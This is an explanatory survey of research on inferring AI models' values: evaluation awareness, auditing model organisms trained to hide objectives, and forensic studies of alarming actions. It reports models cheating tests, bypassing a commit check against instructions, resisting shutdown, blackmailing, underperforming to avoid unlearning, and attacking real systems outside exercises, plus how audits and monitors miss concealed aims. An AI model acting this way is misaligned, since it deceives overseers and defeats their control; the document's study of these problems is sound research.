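V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest amount by which the probability of any kind of action differs between tests and use. I is the mutual information between the cues and the setting, which measures how much the cues reveal about whether the system is being tested. It is 0 if they reveal nothing and about 0.69 nats if they fully reveal the setting. In the second case the bound exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out.

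The same reasoning gives a version that is easier to use. Imagine the best possible guesser, who sees everything the system sees and identifies the setting correctly with probability q. Then

V ≤ 2q − 1

If the best guesser can tell tests from real use 55% of the time, a system that never misbehaves in tests can misbehave in at most 10% of uses. Lowering that limit to 0.3% requires tests so realistic that the guesser is right at most 50.15% of the time. More realistic tests leave fewer kinds of system that fit the results, and they equally limit how much worse a system can behave in tests than in use, but they have to be extremely realistic before the guarantee becomes strong.

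Some tests are now hard to tell from real use, by the measures available. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. Coding sessions are harder to simulate because the agent's tools have to return believable results. When GPT-5.4 had to pick the real session from a pair, it at first chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost chance, once the simulator could draw on the original session, the matching code and records of earlier tool use.

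These figures describe particular guessers, though, while the bound requires the best possible guesser. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks its models may already recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

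*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. A well-informed model could therefore reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however convincing the files and tools are. Evaluators can avoid this by sampling ordinary use, but then they will rarely see the situations that worry them most.

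*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a compromise that Google DeepMind has tried. Its researchers gave Gemini models coding tasks in the company's real safety software, where the models had a chance to weaken their own oversight. The environments alone rarely led the models to suspect a test, and no model schemed unless the researchers had added prompts that encouraged it to pursue goals or think about its situation. This is better evidence than an absence of scheming in obviously artificial scenarios. But the researchers didn't ask the models to tell these tasks from real ones, and they expect that asking would have revealed more awareness of being tested.

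## How much has been recovered when the answer was known

Evaluators who infer a deployed model's values cannot look up the right answer. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing a system's values themselves and then checking how much an observer can recover. They either tell a model to play a role or train it to have some trait. They call the trained versions *model organisms*, after the flies and mice that biologists study.

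### Characters in a dungeon

Starace and Soule had Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, play characters exploring a dungeon of 100 rooms. The prompt gave each character one of four motivations: wealth, safety, exploration or speed. It also assigned one of nine "belief systems" from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which combine a moral stance (good, neutral or evil) with an attitude to rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic). Some rooms contained objects that tested the motivation. A heavy golden idol, for example, is worth taking for a character who wants wealth but not for one in a hurry. Most rooms contained dilemmas that tested the belief system, such as a warden who offers the character power over helpless prisoners.

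After filtering, the researchers had 10,338 games with about 1.2 million recorded steps. They trained one neural network to identify the motivation and another to identify the belief system, then tested both on games not used in training. The motivation network was right 98% to 100% of the time. The belief-system network was right 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

Starace and Soule also express these results in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so it takes 2 bits to pick out one of four equally common motivations and 3.17 bits to pick out one of nine belief systems. The information that a prediction Ŷ gives about the truth Y is

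I(Y; Ŷ) = H(Y) − H(Y | Ŷ)

H(Y) is the uncertainty before seeing the prediction, and H(Y | Ŷ) is the uncertainty left afterwards. The predictions supplied 1.95 of the 2.00 bits for motivations, but only 0.52 of the 3.17 bits for belief systems. The remaining 2.65 bits are equivalent to the uncertainty in choosing among about six equally likely candidates. If the second network's mistakes had been spread evenly over the eight wrong answers, its 34% accuracy would have supplied only about 0.27 bits. It supplied more because the mistakes followed a pattern, so even wrong guesses gave some information about the right answer.

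Much of that pattern came from the network choosing "True Neutral" too often. This is the character who sides with neither good nor evil and neither order nor chaos. True Neutral characters played 11% of the test games, but the network gave this answer for 16% of them, and only 23% of those answers were right. Evil characters were easier to identify than good ones, at 43% on average compared with 30.5%. Starace and Soule suggest that this is because fewer belief systems would lead a character to betray someone than to help someone.

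The networks did much worse on characters played by other models. Accuracy on belief systems fell to 22% for Mistral-7B, 16% for Qwen2.5-7B and 11% for the larger Llama 3.3-70B, where the network labelled 99% of games "lawful good". Starace and Soule describe all three results as chance, although 22% is nearly double the rate for guessing. Accuracy on motivations fell to about 60%. The networks could still identify characters who wanted wealth, but they missed most of those who wanted safety.

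Writing style probably explains part of this. The networks read the characters' questions about each room as well as their actions, and Llama 3.3-70B's questions averaged 40 words, compared with 14 for the original model. A monitor trained on one model could fail in the same way when a developer replaces that model, and nothing in the monitor's output would reveal the failure.

### Whether the characters had the values

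The 34% is a lower bound on how much the games reveal about belief systems. An older type of network reached only 24%, and a better one might exceed 34%. Starace and Soule acknowledge that they can't tell whether the rest of the information is absent from the behaviour or their networks missed it.

It is also unclear how much of the gap between motivations and belief systems reflects a real difference between goals and moral values. The prompt defined each motivation in plain terms, such as "If it has value, you must have it", but for belief systems it referred the model to the game's handbook. The scoring rules also sometimes gave neighbouring belief systems identical marks for the same response to a dilemma, so an observer would find those belief systems hard to tell apart even if the model played every character perfectly.

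A more basic problem is that a prompted role may not control what the model does. In one of the paper's examples, a chaotic evil character receives the warden's offer and reports the abuse to the authorities. Starace and Soule say that this pattern is widespread in their data and probably comes from the model's safety training. If an "evil" character consistently acts kindly, an observer who calls it good has failed to recover the prompted role but may have described the behaviour correctly.

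To exclude characters who strayed from their roles, the researchers kept only games in which the character earned at least 70% of the available points for acting in character. But the evil character who reported the warden received 0.9 out of 1 for that action, so the points are an imperfect check. To the extent the filter worked, it made the task easier than real monitoring, where nobody can remove the occasions when a system acted out of character.

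The experiment therefore measures how well an observer can recover an assigned role. This is useful for predicting how the role will behave, but it is weak evidence about values a model has without being told to adopt them.

### Inferring a reward function that researchers chose

Bou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small language models not to produce toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. They then tried to recover this reward from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original.

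Their method assumes that the reward for a reply o is a weighted sum of its features:

R(o) = θ · φ(o)

φ(o) is a list of numbers that the language model uses internally to represent the text, so the method needs more than black-box access. θ is the list of unknown weights. The method treats the trained model's reply o⁺ as preferred to the original model's reply o⁻ with probability

P(o⁺ over o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α[R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)]))

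This is the noisily rational rule for two options, with α as the consistency parameter, which the researchers fix in advance.

The method starts with a wide distribution over weights, centred on zero, and each pair makes some weights more probable and others less so. Suppose there is only one feature, its weight is either 1 or −1, and α is 1. If the trained model's reply scores 2 points higher on the feature, the probability that it is preferred is 88% under a weight of 1 and 12% under a weight of −1. If the two weights were equally likely at first, the probability that the weight is 1 rises to 88% after this pair and to 98% after a second pair like it. Bou and colleagues added their data in five rounds, and the distribution over weights became narrower in each.

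Adding more pairs would not remove all the ambiguity. Suppose the trained model's replies are always more polite than the original's, and more formal by the same amount. The pairs then determine only the sum of the two weights, so the trained model might value politeness, formality or both. A correct calculation would leave the difference between the weights as uncertain as it was at the start.

Bou and colleagues' calculation can hide this ambiguity because it approximates the distribution by treating the weights as independent. Both weights would then appear to become certain as the pairs accumulated, even though only their sum was known. A narrow distribution is therefore not enough to show that the method has found the right reward. Inference in five rounds also produced a far narrower distribution than inference in a single round, but the two identified the trained model's reply about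 equally often, in 75% and 76% of pairs respectively.

The inferred reward was still informative. On the toxicity task, it picked the trained model's reply in 75% of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model and 77% with an 8-billion-parameter model. On a second task, where a program that scores helpfulness supplied the true reward, it was right about 73% of the time with both models. A wider distribution, meaning greater uncertainty about the reward, was also a useful warning. It distinguished replies to prompts with added irrelevant keywords fairly well, with a score of about 0.87 where guessing would get 0.5.

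Bou and colleagues then used the inferred reward to train the original model again. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. This is good evidence that training on the inferred reward reduces toxicity on similar prompts, but weaker evidence that the inferred reward matches the true one, since Skalse and Abate's results imply that quite different reward functions can be equally useful in the setting they were inferred from.

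### A model trained to conceal its aim

In those experiments, the system was not trying to hide the answer. For a harder test, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the programs that stand in for human judges during training, and to conceal that it was doing so (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues describe the procedure and repeat it in a simpler form with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

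Training began with invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws, such as favouring replies that end with film recommendations. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting most of these flaws. In a final stage, it learned to resist questions about its aim.

The researchers left five flaws out of the second stage to find out what the model had learned. The model had read about these flaws, so it would exploit them if it wanted high scores from reward models, but it would have no reason to if it had learned only a collection of separate habits. In the replication, the second stage increased the exploitation of these flaws too, which suggests a common aim. However, a model that had learned to behave like the AI systems in the documents might do the same, so even here the researchers are less sure what the model values than what they trained it for.

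Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate the original model without telling them its aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. The team that failed must be the one that Goyal and colleagues say had only the ordinary query interface, whereas a team with the weights and training data succeeded. This fits the view that deeper access helps, but a single team with restricted access might also have failed through bad luck or lack of skill.

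The comparison also doesn't separate how much the weights helped from how much the training data helped. The data may have been unusually helpful, since anyone who could search the documents could read descriptions of the flaws the model exploited. When a value arises by accident in ordinary training, probably no document describes it.

The replication better shows what questioning alone can achieve. Before the final stage of training, an automated interrogator could get the model to reveal its aim. Afterwards, it almost never succeeded, even when the researchers told the interrogator what the aim was. They also tried making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and having it complete a sentence about why "the assistant" was behaving strangely. These two indirect approaches had revealed relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model,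 but they revealed almost nothing with the replica.

The researchers then looked inside the replica with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into simpler features. One feature became active when the model recommended films, added pointless decimal places or exploited other flaws, and also when it read the documents that described the flaws. But the researchers already knew the model's aim when they noticed this, and the same feature responded to chemistry and other technical text in the model they had started from. They are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the aim.

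### What extra tools add to an audit

AuditBench allows a more systematic comparison because it replaces the human teams with an AI investigator that can repeat an audit many times. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They also used two methods to teach the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses after each audit and succeeded if any was right.

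Audits that used only ordinary conversation succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful additions were tools in which another model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue, and with the best of these the success rate was 58%. These tools count as black-box because they reveal only the target's outputs. However, they require control over the raw text that the model continues, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer, so an outside auditor with black-box access may still be unable to use them.

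Access to a target's internal activity helped the investigator in some cases and hurt in others, depending on how the researchers had trained the target. Tools for inspecting or altering this activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. For models given the stronger training against confession, such tools lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points on average.

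Extra information shouldn't make a perfect investigator worse, so part of the problem lies in how this investigator used it. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. An internal tool picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator often went back to asking general questions about coding. Another tool altered the target's internal activity to make the target more honest, but the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how a tool is set up for the investigator matters as much as what the tool can do, though they suggest this may change as investigators become more capable.

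Success on this benchmark also does not require identifying a value. An investigator can correctly report that a model flatters users without knowing whether it values their approval, wants them to keep talking, or has merely learned a style. The scoring does not penalise false alarms either, so an investigator who guesses wrong nine times and right the tenth still gets full credit.

### When the model's explanation is true, missing or false

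An audit is much easier if the model gives an honest account of its reasons. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by controlling whether models explained themselves truthfully. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. In one scenario, a model might agree to violate a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to give the true rule as their explanation, some learned to give a false one, and the rest received no training in explaining themselves.

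An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. The table shows how often its predictions were right.

| What the investigator had | True explanations | No trained explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and the best internal method | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
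| Ten decisions and the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

True explanations improved predictions more than any internal method did, while false ones made predictions slightly worse than no explanation. The best internal method was *relevance patching*, which estimates how much each piece of information in the prompt affects the decision. It added about 4 to 6 percentage points regardless of what the model said about itself. Most of the other internal methods added little or nothing. Zhong and colleagues found that these methods mainly detected which information was in the prompt, whether or not the model used it.

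The last row comes from a simple program that doesn't use a language model or look inside the target. It finds decision trees (rules made of yes-or-no questions) that fit the ten decisions, then combines their votes on each new case. When explanations were false, this program did about as well as the best internal method, so knowing the form of the rule helped nearly as much as seeing inside the model. With a real AI system, nobody can be as sure of the rule's form.

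Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what internal access can add for the best possible investigator:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

I is the information, in nats, that the internal method adds about a new decision when the investigator already knows the earlier decisions, the explanation and the new case. If I is 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the behaviour and explanation already determine the new decision, the gain is zero.

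In this experiment, internal access helped mainly when data were scarce. When the investigator had seen only three decisions, relevance patching gave an advantage of about 10 percentage points, which shrank as the investigator saw more. The hidden rules were identifiable, since someone who saw a model's decision in every possible case could predict everything it did. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether internal access can distinguish values that lead to the same behaviour everywhere.

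Explanations also mattered in *How to train your model organism*, where Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in a model that answers medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. They trained only the final answers, so the chains of thought weren't scripted to reveal or conceal the bias. Across 163 models, success in black-box audits had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the chain of thought openly used the bias. Internal tools helped to find the racial bias, but one of them made an age bias harder to find. The auditor began each investigation with ten examples of the target's biased answers, which an auditor of a real medical model wouldn't have.

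### Whether planted values resemble ordinary ones

All these results could mislead if planted values are easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the method of planting matters. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted the quirks with seven training methods, which they adjusted so that models with the same quirk mostly showed it about equally often.

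Even so, some quirks were much easier than others to detect by examining the model's internals. The researchers used *activation oracles*, language models trained to describe another network's internal activity in words. With these, an investigator who didn't know the quirk identified it about 41% of the time on average. The rate was about 11% when the researchers instead built the quirk into one of the model's normal stages of training, which is closer to how an accidental value might arise. It was 16% when a model had picked up the quirk by imitating the replies of another model that had it.

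Most of these tests also compared the altered model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk, and the tools generally performed worse without that comparison. An auditor might have no such version if a value emerged gradually during training. The models were tiny by current standards, and their quirks were much simpler than an aim like avoiding oversight. Even so, the low figures for the more realistic methods are a good reason to suspect that other experiments overstate what internal tools can find.

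Some model organisms may have the opposite problem, because careless training can damage them. Wang and colleagues found that a sample of Pando's models had become worse at ordinary conversation and reasoned in a different style from the original model. They retrained these models with a gentler method and retested the *logit lens*, which shows the words a network ranks as most likely partway through its computation. It was one of the internal tools that had performed poorly in the original experiment, and its results tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Its earlier poor results may therefore partly reflect the damage, although the evidence is only a correlation.

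The search is also easier than it would be with an ordinary model. The investigator in AuditBench knows that there is one planted behaviour to find, and someone has already described that behaviour in a sentence. An ordinary model might have several conflicting values, or none that a sentence could capture. On the other hand, unlike most ordinary models, AuditBench's models were trained to deny their values when questioned.

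Values that arise in ordinary training may also show up in more situations than planted ones do. The "apparent-success-seeking" that Redwood Research describes appeared in everyday work, though nobody had planted it or knew exactly what to look for. Such a broad tendency may be easier to notice from behaviour than a secret loyalty that affects a few topics, but it may be harder to find inside the network if training has spread it across many of the model's ordinary habits.

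## Testing rival explanations of a single action

When a model does something alarming in ordinary work, the investigator has only a record of the action and no motive planted in advance to check an explanation against. *Model Incrimination* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for finding the motive behind one such action, rather than the model's values in general. Its developers now call the method *model forensics*.

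The investigator first reads the chain of thought for ideas about what drove the action. They then look for a change to the situation that would affect the model's behaviour differently depending on which idea is right. They make the change, rerun the model many times, and compare how often the action occurs with and without it. The paper applies this method to six test settings. Nobody knows the true motive in any of them, so the paper relies on several independent experiments that support the same explanation.

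The main aim is to tell mistakes from misalignment, where the model knowingly goes against the user's intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* draws this distinction and makes the general case for the method. The distinction depends on what the model knew, which the action alone rarely shows. A model that suspects it may be causing harm and doesn't check fits neither category well.

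The post's working definition of a motive is a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across contexts. This is close to the interpretationist view of values. The post does not use a stronger definition because one part of a network might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it.

The post also lists ten alarming behaviours for which investigators found benign explanations. In one case, Anthropic planted false and defamatory claims about itself in Claude Opus 4.5's search results, and the model made up other results instead of reporting them. This looked like deception to protect the company, but the model had mistaken the planted text for an attack, and it had been trained to ignore such attacks. Some of the other explanations are hard to call benign. In one, the model cared more about finishing its tasks than about the risks. The cases were chosen to make a point, so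 they don't show how often alarming behaviour has an innocent cause.

### Kimi and the type errors

The post's main worked example concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model. The researchers asked it to make a software project run a type checker before every commit (a saved change to the project). A type checker is a program that finds places where code mixes up different kinds of data. Kimi then had to commit a small file, but the project already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could fix all the errors, or it could commit the file using a workaround that violated its instructions. It used a workaround in 13% of runs.

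In its chain of thought, Kimi often wrote that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and it sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. It may have been avoiding effort, or it may have believed that it wasn't supposed to fix the errors.

If Kimi used workarounds to avoid effort, it should use them less often when there is less work to avoid. The workaround rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of type errors. Another possible explanation is that Kimi misunderstood the task. In that case, it should sometimes make the same mistake when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never recommended leaving the errors alone.

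Neither test would be convincing without the other. The rate could also fall because Kimi treats fixing three old errors as part of the job but not fixing 300, as many programmers would. The third-person answers count against that explanation. The rate would also fall if Kimi was worse at clearing long lists of errors, although its remarks were about the amount of work. *Model Incrimination* concludes that Kimi does tend to choose actions that take less effort.

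A test like this can provide strong evidence. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that with a shorter list of errors, the effort-avoidance explanation predicts a workaround in 3% of runs, while the misunderstanding explanation still predicts 13%. If Kimi then uses a workaround in 3 of 100 runs, this result is about 470 times as probable under the first explanation as under the second.

### Why finding no concealment didn't clear Kimi

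The researchers then asked whether Kimi knew that the user would object. They reasoned that a model that knew this might try to hide the workaround, so they let Kimi choose between a narrow review of its work and a broad one. Only the broad review would catch the workaround. If Kimi was trying to hide it, Kimi should have picked the narrow review more often after using a workaround than after fixing the errors, but the researchers never saw this pattern.

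The warning-shot post treats this result as an absence of evidence and gives several reasons why a guilty model might pass. Kimi may have recognised the choice as a test, or it may not have understood that a narrow review would protect it. It may also have been willing to cut a corner but unwilling to hide it.

A clean result should reassure an investigator more when the test is more likely to catch a guilty model. Suppose the investigator initially puts the chance that Kimi knew the user would object at 20%. A clean result lowers that chance to 11% if the test would expose such a model half the time, but only to 18% if it would expose one a tenth of the time. Researchers could estimate the detection rate by giving the same choice to a model that they know is hiding something.

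The post advises investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless they have good reason to think the experiment would have worked if the hypothesis were true. This is sensible for a test as uncertain as the review choice. But an investigator who gives successes much more weight than failures can keep believing a favourite hypothesis for a long time, so checking whether a test works is especially important here.

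Successful tests can be ambiguous too. In another experiment, the researchers asked Kimi to improve a prompt that would help an older model solve mathematics problems. Kimi often copied answers to the practice problems into the prompt. When the researchers made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. They concluded that it had shown poor judgement rather than deliberately cheated. But a model that was deliberately cheating might also stop, because being asked about it repeatedly suggests that somebody is checking.

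### What obeying a clear instruction shows

Researchers disagree about a similar inference in experiments on shutdown. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had a simple task and faced a shutdown before it could finish. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to complete the task. Some did so in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. The rates depended on the instruction's strength, clarity and position. Surprisingly, models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

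A model might resist shutdown because it values its own survival, or because it is trying to finish its task. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the prompt left unclear to Gemini 2.5 Pro whether completing the task or allowing the shutdown came first. They rewrote the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, and Gemini then complied in all 1,000 runs. Kroiz and Singh note in a guide to designing such experiments that the resistance disappeared even when the model was told it would be wiped and replaced.

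BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small independent replication with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs under the original instructions and in none of another 100 runs under the clearer instructions. Zero cases in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Critics of the Google DeepMind interpretation accept these results but point out that a model can obey a clear instruction and still have a contrary motive. It might recognise that staying switched on would help it finish its task, yet give the instruction more weight. An instruction strong enough to stop the behaviour can therefore also hide the motive that the investigator wants to measure. Suppose that, under a clear instruction, the log-odds of compliance are 8 for a model with no contrary motive and 6 for a model with one. The second model would still comply 99.75%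 of the time, and would have a 78% chance of complying in all of 100 runs.

The two sides partly disagree about which motive matters. A model that resists shutdown only because it would interrupt an assigned task needn't value survival for its own sake. The critics worry about this kind of model too, since it could reason the same way in every new task. Defenders of the Google DeepMind interpretation reply that if the model reliably obeys a clear instruction, developers can manage the problem by always giving one. They are more worried about a model that values its own survival across tasks and puts it above its instructions.

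A further Google DeepMind experiment is more informative about that attachment. The researchers removed the conflict between finishing the task and shutting down by asking models to shut down only after they had finished. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. A model that valued its own survival would still have had a reason to resist, but one that aimed only to finish its task would not. This result doesn't rule out a weak attachment that any request would override, and thirteen models may not all resist for the same reason.

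Kroiz and Singh found that clearer instructions had a similar effect in a test that seemed to reward poor performance. A document told models that if they scored above 50% in arithmetic, their developers wouldn't deploy them and would make them unlearn what they knew. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, and o3 in about 32%. R1's chain of thought suggested that it had read the document as an instruction to do badly. After edits meant to make the user's intent clearer, the rates fell to 4% for R1 and zero for o3. Kroiz and Singh concluded that confusion fully explained the behaviour.

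However, the edits also made the document longer and moved the consequences of a high score into a log of past changes, with a note that models wouldn't see them during the test. A model that wanted to be deployed might have overlooked the consequences there or doubted that they applied, in which case its performance would also have improved. Investigators could check this by counting how often the chains of thought still mentioned the consequences after the edits.

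### One sentence in the blackmail scenario

In a well-known scenario from Anthropic, a model working for a company learns that it faces replacement and that an employee is having an affair. Many models used the affair for blackmail. In an experiment described in the warning-shot post, Hopman and colleagues deleted one sentence from a version of the prompt. The sentence told the model to analyse its situation and what this meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without it, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

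The sentence clearly had a large effect, but more than one explanation is possible. The model may have taken it as an instruction to protect its goals, in which case the prompt supplied the motive and the blackmail was partly obedience. Or the sentence may have drawn the model's attention to a threat it already cared about, and so only made an existing motive relevant.

Macar and colleagues provide some evidence against the second explanation. They found that sentences expressing self-preservation in the chain of thought had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. If a concern for survival drove the behaviour, we would expect those sentences to matter, though the concern could also affect behaviour without appearing in the text. The 18% of runs that still ended in blackmail without the sentence also need an explanation.

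Newer models are harder to study with this scenario because they seldom blackmail anyone in it. In a July 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but also concerning behaviour in other simulated deployments. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of prompts that guide ethical reasoning, reran versions of the blackmail scenario and a related corporate espionage scenario. None of its 48 runs produced the harmful action.

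Those runs covered 16 combinations of model, scenario and prompt, three times each. Taken together, they suggest an average rate below about 6%, but three clean runs of one combination are compatible with a rate as high as 63%. The study concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios. A model may have learned to refuse in a famous scenario without losing the motive that once led to blackmail there.

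### What ape language research got wrong

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises the blackmail study and many others about *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe caused great excitement by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to prove that his chimpanzee Nim could use language, later recorded and counted Nim's signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim often just kept signing until he got what he wanted.

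Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes. In a famous example, GPT-4 reportedly hired a worker online and deceived them into solving a CAPTCHA. But a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing, and the full prompts aren't public, so it's hard to know how much of the plan came from the model.

The second criticism is that many studies lack proper controls or a clear alternative hypothesis. One study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, although a model may play an unexpected move because it is bad at chess. Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's claim about o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

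Summerfield and colleagues also find the theory behind these studies unclear. If researchers tell a model to finish its work no matter what and also to shut down, its wavering may show little more than that the instructions conflict. They suggest testing the same conflict in a harmless story, such as one in which a model must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over desserts, its wavering over shutdown is poor evidence of a wish to survive.

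Their last complaint is about language that credits models with human mental states without enough evidence. For example, they object to saying that a model is "pretending", because pretending seems to require that the model have an identity of its own behind the role. They argue that the risk of scheming is serious enough to require better evidence, and they do not conclude that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future models.

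Later work answers some of these criticisms well. The forensic studies report rates instead of striking examples, and they look for ordinary explanations first. *SchemeArena* (2026) systematically varies its scenario conditions and separates a model's tendency to scheme voluntarily from its ability to scheme with guidance. It also examines whether scheming in the chain of thought leads to scheming actions, and whether those actions can occur without it. *Narration-of-Thought* registered its prediction before running the experiment, which makes it harder to reinterpret an unwelcome result.

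The scenarios are still often artificial. Kroiz and Singh recommend realistic settings with clear instructions and no hints towards bad behaviour, but they concede that current models seldom show the behaviours under study unless the scenario is somewhat contrived. Researchers also still use mentalistic language. Calling Kimi "lazy" does little harm if the word only means that it takes more shortcuts when there is more work. But the definition of misalignment requires that the model *knew* it was violating the user's intent. Summerfield and colleagues would want separate evidence of that knowledge, which the Kimi investigation couldn't provide.

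### How far to trust the chain of thought

All these methods become much weaker if investigators can't read the chain of thought. The warning-shot post points out that even a perfect monitor that answered yes-or-no questions about a model's behaviour wouldn't replace the chain of thought, because investigators would still have to think of the right question. Few people would have thought to ask, for example, whether Claude Opus 4.5 had mistaken its search results for an attack.

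A chain of thought can suggest hypotheses even if it isn't completely truthful. If it suggests the wrong motive, the investigator wastes an experiment, but the result can reveal the mistake. A motive that never appears in the text is a bigger problem, because the investigator may never test for it. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models often changed their answers after seeing a hint but mentioned relying on it in only 20% to 30% of cases.

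Stated reasons can also mislead researchers about which motive matters most. Singh and Kroiz asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors, and let it discover that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance. The model disclosed the problem in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, it never did. Removing only the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, and this effect was about three times as large as that of any other single change. Yet ethics wasn't the reason the model gave most often.

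How often Kimi disclosed the problem also depended on the recipient. It did so in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 29% when writing to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. Singh and Kroiz infer that Kimi was partly responding to the recipient's financial stake. This is plausible, but Kimi may also have been weighing confidentiality, since a board is entitled to see internal documents that a reporter is not.

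Several Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises that were accidentally connected to the internet. In their chains of thought, the models generally described what they were doing as part of a simulation or exercise, and Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. In a later assessment, in 2026, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said.

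For that assessment, Anthropic added evidence that the systems were real and reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record. In runs from one of these points, the share in which the model acknowledged that the systems might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting only because it believed the systems were simulated, weakening that belief should have made it act less often.

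When told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, the model stopped pursuing its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model may therefore have needed to be nearly certain of this before it would stop, which would make its behaviour more like recklessness than deliberate harm.

Other experiments suggest that the model's earlier actions had biased its judgement. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. In the original chain of thought, the model had clearly made that judgement after only about 1% of its actions. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model immediately in 90% of runs if the reminder came last, but in only 40% if the researchers inserted it three turns earlier.

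Claude Opus 4.7 responded differently in another of the incidents. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Both models had attacked real systems, but they reacted differently to new information, which suggests that their behaviour had different causes and would need different remedies.

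These reruns start partway through the original record, so some of the bad behaviour in them may simply continue what came before. Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than reruns, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But reruns don't require the model to know or report its own reasons, which matters most when researchers are testing whether its reasoning was biased.

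### What the experiments assume

Interventions can distinguish between explanations that fit the same record because those explanations predict different behaviour in a new situation. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, since a suitable planner can make any values fit the model's responses to every experiment too. Investigators therefore have to assume something about the planner. For example, if a model uses workarounds to avoid effort, it should use fewer when the list of errors is shorter, but only if it is reasonably competent at avoiding effort.

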